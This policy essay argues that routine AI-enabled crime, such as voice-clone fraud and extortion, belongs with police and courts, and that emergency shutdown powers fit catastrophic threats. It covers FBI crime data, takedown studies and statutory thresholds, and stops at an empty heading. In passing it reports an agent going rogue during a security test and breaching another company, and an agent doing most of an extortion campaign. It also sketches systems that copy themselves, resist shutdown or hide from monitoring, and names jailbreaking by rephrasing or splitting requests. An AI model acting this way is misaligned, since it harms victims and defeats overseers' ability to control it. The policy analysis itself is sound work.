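# Separating AI-enabled crime from catastrophic AI threats in law and emergency powers

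## The question and the argument in outline

Most harmful uses of artificial intelligence (AI) are already crimes. A fraudster who clones a relative's voice to ask for money commits fraud, and a hacker who has an AI model write the malicious code still breaks the laws against hacking. But a few possible threats, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a system that its developer could not stop, might kill many people or disable essential services before any court could act. One proposal is to handle these threats separately from AI-enabled crime. Police, prosecutors and courts would deal with the crimes under ordinary procedure, and governments would reserve emergency powers, such as authority to order a model shut down, for the catastrophic threats.

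The practical question behind the proposal is who should respond when someone does harm with AI, and with which powers. The company that runs a model can suspend an account or repair a safeguard. A bank can freeze a transfer, and the police can investigate. A regulator can fine a company or set conditions on what it sells. An official with an emergency power can act at once, before the usual proof and procedure, for a limited time and purpose. Governments have already begun to turn to emergency powers. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that the US government forced two models from the developer Anthropic offline in June 2026. Rozen (2026) described in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* a bill that would let US homeland security officials order such shutdowns.

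### Models, jailbreaks and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability and sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power, so a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary in two years. A law about frontier models therefore needs a test that changes as the frontier advances.

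Developers build safeguards into these models, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters that block their answers. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that users can still sometimes jailbreak a model just by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The use of a jailbreak is little evidence of how serious a case is, since the same trick might produce a crude joke or instructions for a weapon.

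An open-weight model is one whose weights (the trained numbers that determine its output) anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. A shutdown order can work on a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but no one could fully comply with such an order for an open-weight model.

### Three sources of harm

Harm from AI can come from misuse, accident or loss of control. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that the system may work exactly as its designers intended, and the danger comes from the person's purpose. An accident is unintended harm that stops once someone notices and corrects the fault, such as when a model gives false medical advice or an engineer connects it to the wrong database. Loss of control means an AI system acts against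 its developer's or operator's intentions in a way they cannot readily stop.

Definitions of "loss of control" vary. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which nobody controls the system and there is no clear way to regain control. That is too narrow for a discussion of emergency powers, because governments need to intervene while control can still be regained. A milder case has already happened. According to Rozen, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its agents (a model equipped to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) had gone rogue during a security test and triggered a hack that compromised the infrastructure of the AI startup Hugging Face.

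*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists several other ways to divide AI risks, including one that separates misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment, where a system's goals conflict with what people want from it, is the usual explanation for loss of control, and mistakes are roughly accidents. This report has no category for structural risks, such as mass unemployment or the slow decay of trust in news. They matter, but they build up through the choices of millions of people, so there is no offender to arrest or single system to switch off.

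The sources can also mix. A person may deliberately instruct an agent to evade its overseers, and the agent may then go much further than that person wanted. And the source of a harm does not settle its size:

| Source | Bounded and mostly recoverable harm | Very large, fast and hard-to-reverse harm |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A scammer imitates an executive's voice and obtains a transfer | A group jailbreaks a public model for help with a biological weapon |
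| Accident | A coding assistant writes a bug that takes a shop's website down | A faulty system blacks out a regional power grid |
| Loss of control | An agent under test breaks into another company's computers | A system copies itself to outside data centres and resists shutdown |

The right-hand column is hypothetical. Its biological weapon and self-copying system resemble scenarios that *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses to examine how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI emergencies.

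The proposal to separate crime from catastrophe divides this table by column, according to the size and speed of the harm. The row still matters when choosing a response, because it largely determines whether there is anyone to prosecute. Most misuse involves a person who intended it. An accident may be the fault of a careless company, which is usually a matter for civil courts and regulators. If a system is out of human control, there may be no human wrongdoer, and the threat of prison does not deter the system.

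### Punishing afterwards and controlling beforehand

A state can respond to a harm after it happens (*ex post*) or restrict the activity that might cause it (*ex ante*). In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) classify licensing, testing before release and restrictions on what a model can do as *ex ante*, and incident reporting and duties to take down content as *ex post*.

The line is less clear than the two labels suggest. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that a lawsuit for damages comes after the harm, yet the threat of one makes companies more careful in advance. Criminal punishment also comes after the offence, but much of its value lies in deterring other people. Deterrence works only if the potential offender is a person who expects a real chance of arrest and cares about the penalty. Criminal law can also apply before the harm occurs, since attempt and conspiracy are offences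 even when the plan fails.

Prior control requires the authorities to predict the harm, and with a general-purpose technology they may easily restrict too much. Developers pay for it first and pass the expense on to customers. Punishment afterwards lets a society learn from actual cases before it makes rules, but victims bear the loss in the meantime and may never recover it.

The classic framework for choosing between the two is by the legal economist Steven Shavell. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared civil liability for accidents with safety regulation and identified four considerations:

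- whether the private parties or the public authority know more about the risk;
- whether the party at fault could pay for all of the harm;
- how likely that party is to escape a lawsuit altogether;
- what each system costs to run.

Shavell was writing about accidents and damages, so his framework has to be adapted to apply to crime. Inability to pay corresponds to the limits of punishment, since no sentence grows in proportion to the number of victims, and the chance of escaping suit corresponds to the chance of escaping arrest.

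Emergency powers are an unusual form of prior control. A licensing rule applies to everyone in advance and leaves time for argument, whereas an emergency order applies to one company or system, at short notice, on evidence that would not yet satisfy a court. Most of the dispute about AI and emergency powers concerns such orders. Someone can favour compulsory testing of frontier models and oppose shutdown orders, or the reverse.

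### The case for two tracks

The argument for the proposal has four premises:

1. Ordinary law can handle most AI misuse.
2. Ordinary law is not a reliable defence against the worst threats.
3. Emergency powers are costly when governments use them on ordinary crime, and they tend to spread.
4. Officials can tell the two kinds of case apart in time.

Therefore crime should go to the police and the courts, and governments should keep emergency powers for catastrophe.

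In the conclusion, "crime" is shorthand for routine AI-enabled crime, meaning an offence that existed before AI and that AI makes cheaper, faster or easier, with harm that is bounded and mostly recoverable. "Catastrophe" means a catastrophic threat, a danger of very large, fast and hard-to-reverse harm. The shorthand can mislead because many catastrophes would also be crimes. Someone who releases a pathogen, for example, commits murder and could still be tried for it under the proposal, which concerns who acts first, and with what authority, while the harm can still be prevented.

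The conclusion also depends on a value judgement that the four premises leave out, that a state should use the least intrusive power that will work. Many lawyers would readily agree with it. But someone who thought that any use of a model for fraud justified withdrawing it could accept every factual premise and still reject the conclusion.

The consequences for the argument depend on which premise fails. If ordinary law coped badly with AI-enabled fraud, that would be a reason to give the police more staff or to put duties on banks and AI companies, but only a weak reason to let a minister switch models off. If ordinary law were adequate even for the worst threats, there would be no case for emergency powers. If those powers imposed few burdens and stayed within their purpose, using them on fraudsters as well would do little harm. If officials could not tell a crime from a catastrophe until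 too late, the scheme would be useless in practice. This looks like the weakest point, since the proposal could fail here even if the other three premises were true.

The two tracks also leave out bounded accidents and preventive measures. Testing before release, for example, is neither policing nor emergency action.

### Two opposite mistakes

An official with incomplete information can make two kinds of mistake. The first is a false alarm, in which the official treats a crime as a catastrophe. For example, the government might shut down a model that millions of people rely on because a few fraudsters used it, or because someone found a jailbreak that turned out to be trivial. The second is to treat a catastrophe as a crime, so that investigators collect evidence, apply for warrants and write to foreign police forces while the harm continues.

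Bengio and colleagues call a related problem in policymaking generally the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. During an incident, the same dilemma arises within hours.

Officials can weigh the two mistakes by comparing their expected harm. Let *p* be the probability that an incident is a real catastrophic threat, *M* the harm from missing one, and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Assume, generously, that an emergency order always works. Acting then has the lower expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed catastrophe is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, officials should act when the probability exceeds one in a thousand.

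Officials who intervened at exactly one in a thousand would cause 999 false alarms for each real catastrophe they stopped, and a clever advocate could probably argue that almost any serious jailbreak meets that threshold. Supporters of the two-track proposal reply that *F* is larger than it looks, because a false alarm does more than deprive users of a service that day. It also contributes to function creep, the spread of a power from the purpose that justified it to other purposes. If each mistaken order makes the next one easier to issue, *F* should include the harm from the whole series. Moving the threshold reduces either false alarms or missed catastrophes but increases the other, whereas better evidence about *p* reduces both.

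### Where the evidence lies

There have been so few AI shutdowns that very little of the relevant evidence is about them. Each premise therefore has to rely on an older body of work.

The nearest evidence on whether ordinary law can handle most misuse is research on how many cybercrime victims report the crime, how often investigators identify a suspect, and whether foreign police cooperate. Curl and Rozenshtein state that legal enforcement needs identifiable defendants within the reach of a court. Records of AI-enabled fraud and extortion add to this evidence, but Bengio and colleagues warn that systematic data on how common and how severe these offences are remain limited, partly because embarrassed victims keep quiet.

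The claim that ordinary law is unreliable against the worst threats draws on the economics of liability that Shavell helped to found, on studies of whether threats of punishment deter terrorists, and on technical research into what AI systems can do. The evidence for this claim is more theoretical. The World Internet Conference report calls for governments and developers to be able to shut down or roll back systems where harm may be widespread and hard to reverse, but it acknowledges that the conditions that could trigger such risks are not understood well enough.

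The main sources on the harms and spread of emergency powers are counterterrorism after 2001 and the constitutional law of emergencies. The comparison with counterterrorism is imperfect because its powers mainly affect suspects and their communities, while a shutdown order affects a company and its customers, who may be better placed to complain.

Fields in which people must classify an event before they understand it, such as intelligence warning, computer intrusion response and disease outbreak detection, can help show how to tell AI-enabled crime from a catastrophic AI threat in time. Wasil and colleagues drew on counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning for this reason, and recommended that governments decide in advance which conditions would trigger an emergency plan. In one of their scenarios, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model. Recognizing such a threat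 early could be hard, because the first sign of the theft might be a network intrusion much like the ones that company security teams deal with every week.

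## Routine AI-enabled crime and the reach of ordinary law

The first premise of the two-track argument is that ordinary law can handle most AI misuse. This could mean only that criminal law already forbids the conduct, or also that police, courts and companies keep the harm within tolerable limits. Criminal law does forbid nearly all AI misuse, but enforcement is much patchier, and was patchy long before criminals used AI.

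Routine AI-enabled crime consists of old offences that AI makes easier to commit. A rough check is to take the AI out of the description and see whether a crime remains. Someone who threatens to publish stolen files unless the owner pays commits extortion whether a person or a model wrote the note. The harm falls on particular victims and does not spread by itself, although many small crimes can add up to a very large loss. A society can recover from these crimes more readily than some victims can. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), agents who warned people caught in cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025 referred 38 of them to specialists for suicide intervention.

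Writers on AI threats often don't distinguish AI-enabled crime from catastrophic threats. In *Weaponized AI*, Wagman lists automated phishing and deepfake fraud alongside attacks on power grids and AI-assisted bioweapons, and concludes that the stakes are "existential". That may be true of bioweapons, but another case Wagman cites, in which a fake finance chief on a video call persuaded an employee to transfer $25 million, was a very large theft.

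### Old offences and new ones

Prosecutors rarely need a new offence for these cases. The table lists the main existing offences and their maximum sentences, with the law of England and Wales in the last column.

| Conduct | US federal law | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud with a cloned voice or face | Wire fraud, 20 years | Fraud Act 2006, 10 years |
| Extortion over stolen data | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 5 years for a first conviction; Hobbs Act, 20 years | Blackmail under the Theft Act 1968, 14 years |
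| Hacking | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 10 years for a first conviction for deliberate damage | Computer Misuse Act 1990, 10 years for impairing a computer, and life for the gravest attacks |
| Distributing AI-altered sexual images of a real child | Child pornography statutes, 20 years | Protection of Children Act 1978, 10 years |
| Sharing faked sexual images of an adult | No general federal crime before 2025, though many states had one | Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended in 2023, 2 years |

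Courts applied existing laws to AI-made material before legislators wrote special ones. In October 2024, Bolton Crown Court in England sentenced a man to 18 years for offences that included using AI software to turn photographs of real children into abuse images.

The clearest gap in existing law was fake sexual images of adults. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is a real photograph or a "digital forgery". The maximum sentence is two years in prison where the victim is an adult and three where the victim is a child. Since May 2026 websites have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In England and Wales it was already an offence to share a deepfake of this kind, but not to make one. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an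 offence to create one of an adult or to ask someone else to, and ministers brought that provision into force in early 2026. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, targeted tools as well as images, with up to five years in prison for possessing or supplying AI tools designed to make child abuse images.

Legislators have mostly responded to AI-enabled fraud by adding penalties to conduct that was already criminal. In April 2025, New Jersey enacted a law with up to five years in prison for making or sharing deceptive AI-generated media for unlawful purposes, and Pennsylvania created an offence of digital forgery that July. In Congress, the proposed AI Fraud Deterrence Act of November 2025 would raise the maximum penalties for fraud committed with AI. Longer sentences probably do little to deter this fraud, because wire fraud already carried up to 20 years and the likelihood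 of getting caught deters much more than the length of the sentence, as Nagin (2013) concluded in a research review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*.

### How much crime, and how much of it involves AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. Their reported losses came to $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The 2025 report was the first in which the FBI counted complaints involving AI. There were 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, which works out at 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of the money. The share varies a great deal by type of crime:

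| Crime type | All complaints | AI-labelled complaints | AI share of complaints | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Romance and similar confidence scams | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Business email compromise (fake payment instructions) | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% | none reported |

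Investment fraud accounts for about 70% of the AI-labelled losses. Scams that use a cloned voice to imitate a relative in distress get a lot of press, but their reported victims lost just over $5 million.

These shares include only complaints in which the person filing mentioned AI, as the trade news site PPC Land pointed out, so the true share is almost certainly higher. Someone who chatted for weeks with a fluent scammer may never suspect that a model wrote the messages. The shares probably also include some false positives, since a victim of a fake "AI trading" fund would mention AI even if the swindlers used none.

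beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reported that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, put the true cost of online crime to Americans in 2025 at $148.2 billion and the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. It is unclear whether the first figure includes the second. The federation built its estimate on the FBI's data, and both of its totals are about seven times the FBI's. Its AI share is therefore also about 4%, and adds no new evidence about how much criminals use AI.

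*The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the annual cybercrime assessment by the EU police agency Europol, calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organized crime. It describes chatbots that speak to potential victims by phone and pass the promising ones to human operators, and generative AI that writes the operators' scripts. Its chapter on automation and AI gives examples of such tools but no percentages.

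On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software, designed for testing an organization's own defences, that lets an AI model operate hacking tools by itself. They ran it on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC based its warning on incidents reported by organizations in several sectors and did not quantify the rise. It also said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses. Three weeks earlier, British officials had pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws but conceded that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

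Businesses in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorized access to personal data in the first 16 days of October 2026, against 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the entire previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to more than 50. The total leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, so the real number may be higher. *Double Trouble* (2026), a staff article on the news site Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools but gives no share. A fivefold rise within weeks is hard to explain without some change in the attackers' methods, and the timing matches the British warning. But companies discover breaches late and report them in clusters, and reports can multiply once a few large companies have come forward, so the size of AI's contribution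 remains a guess.

### From a complaint to an arrest

A cybercrime case usually starts with a victim's report, but a single report is rarely much use by itself. IC3 receives almost 3,000 complaints a day, and they are most useful when linked to each other. Complaints to the centre tied $48.7 million in losses to one network based in Noida, India, and this encouraged India's Central Bureau of Investigation to pursue it. In December 2025 the bureau raided the network's call centre and arrested six people for cheating more than 600 Americans.

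Most cases stall at attribution, when investigators try to trace internet addresses, payments and server rentals back to a person. Criminals send their traffic through strangers' home devices, chain several virtual private networks together, and rent servers through layers of subleases in different countries. Each layer requires another legal request to another government, and Europol reports that providers have often deleted the data by the time investigators ask for it.

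If police can locate the servers, they can seize them, which interrupts the crime and may yield evidence about customers and accomplices. In November 2025 Swiss and German officers shut down Cryptomixer, a service that had hidden the origin of more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin since 2016. They seized three servers, 12 terabytes of data and over €25 million in cryptocurrency.

Arrests depend on cooperation from the country where the suspect lives. The FBI helped Indian police make about 175 arrests in 13 joint operations during 2025. In October 2025 Austrian, Estonian, Latvian and Finnish authorities broke up a Latvian ring that used at least 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards to rent out phone numbers to fraudsters. Its customers had used the numbers to open more than 49 million online accounts. Breaking up one such ring may do more good than arresting hundreds of individual scammers.

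When a government will not hand over a suspect, other governments can impose sanctions on that person. They publish the suspect's name, freeze any assets within reach and make it illegal to pay the suspect, which gives a company's lawyers and insurers a reason to refuse a ransom.

Police can sometimes recover the money even if they never identify the thief. An FBI team asks banks to freeze a fraudulent transfer before the recipient moves it on. In 2025 it did so in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. In April a city government in Oregon lost over $6 million to a fake payment request. The FBI had already flagged the receiving account because of a theft from a Missouri pensioner the month before, and the bank recalled the transfer. But the team acted in only a tiny fraction of a million complaints, and its method relies on banks. Cryptocurrency featured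 in about 74% of the AI-labelled losses, against 54% of all losses, so AI-enabled fraud is probably harder to reverse than fraud in general.

AI companies add a way of detecting crime that police did not have before, because a company that runs its own model can see what its users ask for and may discover a crime before any victim does. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to classify. About 69% of the users had sought help with developing attack tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% had used the model to move from machine to machine inside a network they had broken into. The share of users whom Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may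 explain part of that increase, and the rating is Anthropic's own, but use of its model, Claude, in live break-ins also grew.

A banned offender loses an account. Anthropic also passes technical indicators and findings to government and industry, but that falls far short of giving a prosecutor a named defendant. It is harder to decide when a company should report a particular user to the police. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had banned the attacker's account the previous June but had not told the police, because it judged that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent threat. A low threshold for reporting would have covered that case, but it would also send the police the private conversations of a great many people who were never going to hurt anyone.

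### Two extortion cases

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes an extortionist who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organizations, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The extortionist gave the agent a file of standing instructions and had it scan thousands of remote-access systems for weak points. Once inside a network, the agent helped to steal passwords, disguise the hacking tools from security software and decide which files to copy. It then used the stolen financial records to estimate how much each victim could pay, and drafted the ransom notes. The extortionist threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting it as a ransomware gang would, and some demands exceeded $500,000.

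Every stage of this was an offence under laws from the last century. AI contributed labour, apparently allowing one person to do work that might have taken a team. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a filter to catch similar activity and shared technical details with the authorities, but did not publicly identify the offender.

A human hacker's case shows how ordinary law works when police do find the offender. In late 2024 Matthew Lane, a Massachusetts college student, used a contractor's stolen login to enter the systems of PowerSchool, a company that stores records for schools. The data covered more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers, and the ransom demand was about $2.85 million in Bitcoin. Lane pleaded guilty in June 2025 to charges that included cyber extortion and unauthorized access to computers. In October, less than a year after the intrusion, a federal judge sentenced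 him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution. Prosecutors did not mention AI and would not have needed to, since the same charges would fit the Claude Code extortionist.

Lane, however, lived in Massachusetts. His conviction also did not undo the theft. Although PowerSchool had paid a ransom, extortionists still approached individual schools with the stolen data in 2025.

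### What takedowns achieve

The best evidence on police operations concerns "booter" sites, which charge a few tens of dollars a month to knock a website or rival gamer offline by flooding the target with traffic. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) measured five years of these attacks, using decoy servers that attackers mistook for vulnerable machines and the usage counts that the sites published. They then fitted a statistical model to the weekly numbers to see whether attacks fell below the expected level after each police action.

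Well-publicized court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. Closing a single site reduced attacks only briefly, but broader disruption had a longer effect. Attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks after a large hacking forum closed its section for booter sellers, and by about a third for at least 10 weeks after the FBI combined arrests with the seizure of 15 sites in December 2018. Search advertisements, one of the cheapest measures, also appear to have worked. While Britain's National Crime Agency ran ads telling would-be buyers that booting was illegal, attacks on British targets levelled off as attacks elsewhere kept growing.

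These are before-and-after comparisons, so something else could have caused any one of the falls. Booter customers are often teenagers, who may scare more easily than professional criminals. The effect may also weaken with repetition. Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, found that in a later campaign, a wave of seizures in December 2022 suppressed attacks for about six weeks, while another in May 2023 had less effect.

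Law enforcement agencies used similar methods against LockBit, a group of professional criminals. Its core members wrote ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and supplied it to "affiliates", who carried out the break-ins and handed over a share of the ransom. In February 2024 the National Crime Agency, the FBI and partners in other countries took control of LockBit's website, seized 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and obtained keys that let victims unlock their files. Police in Poland and Ukraine arrested two people. LockBit had a new site running within days. In May the US, British and Australian governments named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as its leader and imposed sanctions on him, and the US government offered a reward of up to $10 million.

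The National Crime Agency reported that May that LockBit's monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73% and that its active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69. The agency was judging its own operation, so its figures are not ideal evidence, but payment estimates also show a decline. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that LockBit's income fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024 and that ransomware payments as a whole fell by roughly a third over the year.

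LockBit survived and was still seventh among the ransomware types that victims most often reported to the FBI in 2025. Ransomware complaints rose from 3,156 in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025, and the FBI identified 63 new variants. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands that year and attributes the number partly to the aftermath of police action. The drug trade on the dark web also continued after police action. Police closed Archetyp, a market with more than 600,000 users, in June 2025. A new market called BlackOps opened in July with about 42,000 listings and had nearly 64,000 by the end of November.

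This kind of enforcement lowers criminals' income, breeds mistrust among them and sets them back for weeks or months, so it has to be repeated.

### Shelter, scale and the case for something stronger

Critics of the premise can accept all of this and still argue that it misses the trend. Khoroshev is in Russia, whose constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, and many of the worst fraud compounds are in parts of Southeast Asia where local police cannot or will not act. Few offenders anywhere are arrested. Eoyang, Peters and colleagues (2018) estimated in *To Catch a Hacker* that about three in every 1,000 reported cyber incidents in the United States led to an arrest. That figure makes policing look worse than it is, because a single offender may have hundreds of victims, but even a tenfold correction would raise it to only about 3%.

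AI could also widen the gap between police and criminals, because a police force needs years to recruit and train investigators, while a gang can double its output by paying for more computing. Europol calls this a "velocity gap". Shops, an airline, a university hospital and a life insurer were among the Japanese organizations that disclosed possible leaks in the last week of October alone. Incidents on this scale lead politicians to use stronger language. Japan's ruling party spoke of "a state of emergency in cyber space" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*), and the government promised a package of emergency countermeasures.

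Defenders of the two-track proposal can accept nearly every fact in this objection and still deny that it supports shutdown powers. Switching off a model would not bring anyone in Russia or Cambodia to court, and it would not remove all the tools. Some of the attackers the NCSC described were running open models, which would keep working after any shutdown order. Others were using illegally resold access to commercial models, and a shutdown would stop them only until they switched to something else. Rescorla (2026) argues in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that stopping sophisticated users from misusing models is impractical because open models are already good enough for many criminal purposes, so policy should concentrate on the harm further downstream.

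There is a lot to do downstream. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC says that established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. That means installing updates promptly, requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping backups that an intruder cannot reach. The hacking frameworks are also noisy, at least for now, so an organization that monitors its network has a good chance of noticing them. In *Cyber chief*, a statement from November 2026, the agency blames years of "tech on the cheap" and calls for urgent investment in resilience. For fraud, the FBI's freezes show how much depends on the first few hours, which requires enough staff and banks that respond quickly. Europol adds that a bank can lose its licence for facilitating financial crime, while the big platforms that carry fraudulent advertisements face no comparable penalty. An ordinary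 statute could create one.

This reply is weakest on commercial models. Criminals do use them, as Anthropic's bans show, and Europol notes that fraudsters frequently rely on jailbroken public models. If the best hosted models were far more useful for crime than the open ones, withdrawing one would hinder offenders for a while. But the company running it can already close offenders' accounts individually without cutting off everyone else. A shutdown order would help only if the company refused to act or could not tell its criminal users from the rest.

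Better defences will also take time. Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. Losses will probably rise in the meantime, and they will fall hardest on older people and on small organizations with no security staff. Americans aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-labelled losses in 2025, an average of about $112,000 per complaint. The premise therefore holds for the law as written. It holds for enforcement only in the limited sense that more police, faster banks and better-maintained computers would reduce the harm, while an order to shut down a model would do little to reduce it.

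## What counts as a catastrophic threat

The two-track proposal keeps emergency powers for catastrophic threats, so officials need a definition that they can apply before the harm has happened. A catastrophic threat is a credible danger of an event that would:

- kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, including the cost of lost essential services; and
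- do most of that harm before ordinary legal procedure could stop it.

The event must also meet at least one of three conditions: its effects would be very hard to reverse, it would strike many systems at once, or society could not recover from it by the usual means.

"Credible" means that officials have evidence about a particular group, model or system. Any very capable model carries some general risk of helping someone cause great harm, and its developer can plan for that risk continually. That risk becomes a credible threat when, for example, investigators learn that a group has a dangerous pathogen and has been asking a model how to spread it. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from American state laws. Other figures would also be reasonable, and some legislators have chosen them.

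### The numbers in laws and bills

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to harm above those two figures in a single incident. New York adopted almost the same wording in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act before it took effect. In the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same figures, while the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the shutdown bill that Rozen described, uses much lower ones.

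The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, lists types of risk but sets no numerical thresholds. China grades cybersecurity incidents on four levels, the highest being "particularly major", according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025).

| Law, bill or code | People | Money | Other conditions |
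|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | A single incident, arising in one of three ways |
| New York RAISE Act as amended, in force from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Same as California | Same as California, but excluding falls in share value | A single incident; also covers help with cyber weapons |
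| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | At least 10 killed | At least $100 million in economic damage | Conduct that a developer or operator did not intend; three other triggers require no harm |
| EU code of practice | No figure | No figure | Four listed risks |
| China, top level of cybersecurity incident | Loss of personal data of more than 100 million people | Direct loss of more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million) | Or critical infrastructure stops for 6 hours, or loses its main functions for 24 |

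The test in SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, and the total must exceed 50. A chemical release that put 51 people in intensive care and killed nobody would meet this threshold, but an attack that killed exactly 50 and injured no one else would not.

Under SB 53, the harm must also come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight. If a hacker directed a model through every step of an attack on a power grid and 200 people died, SB 53 would apparently not cover the case, because the model would have acted under human oversight. The FRONTIER Act narrows this gap by adding cyber weapons to the list.

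That bill's emergency orders depend on an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". But a catastrophic risk is only a possibility of harm, and that possibility can be present for years without the harm being close. Read literally, "imminent" therefore adds very little, and a court would have to decide whether Congress meant that the harm must be close.

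Three of the four triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act require no harm, and injuries do not count toward any of them. The three are interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from monitoring, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples of this scenario include a system that alters safety restrictions without permission, so an office agent that switched off a security setting to finish a task faster might qualify. The bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (simulated attacks to find a system's flaws) or "other structured testing". The OpenAI agent that compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026 was undergoing a security test, so the company's lawyers could argue that the bill would not have applied. Officials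 could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agent had left.

The EU code's four "systemic risks" are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The list works well enough for developers to plan around, but it would be useless as a trigger for emergency powers because each heading covers everything from an attempt that fails immediately to a disaster.

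China's top level is low enough to include ordinary crime. Matthew Lane stole data on about 70 million people from PowerSchool, which is below the Chinese threshold for people affected, but the $14 million a judge ordered him to repay is close to the financial threshold. A separate Chinese guide for generative AI grades incidents by business losses and the importance of the affected services and data, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Neither scale really defines catastrophe. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) reserve that word for events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They consider this threshold consistent with both SB 53 and the top tier of China's natural disaster plan.

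Two states have already halved their thresholds. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 set the figure at more than 100 people, according to an Assembly committee analysis, and the original RAISE Act also set it at 100, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. Scholars sometimes set the threshold far higher. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives "several million fatalities" as an example of catastrophic harm, which is several hundred thousand times the death toll in the Kill Switch Act.

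### Four tests that a body count misses

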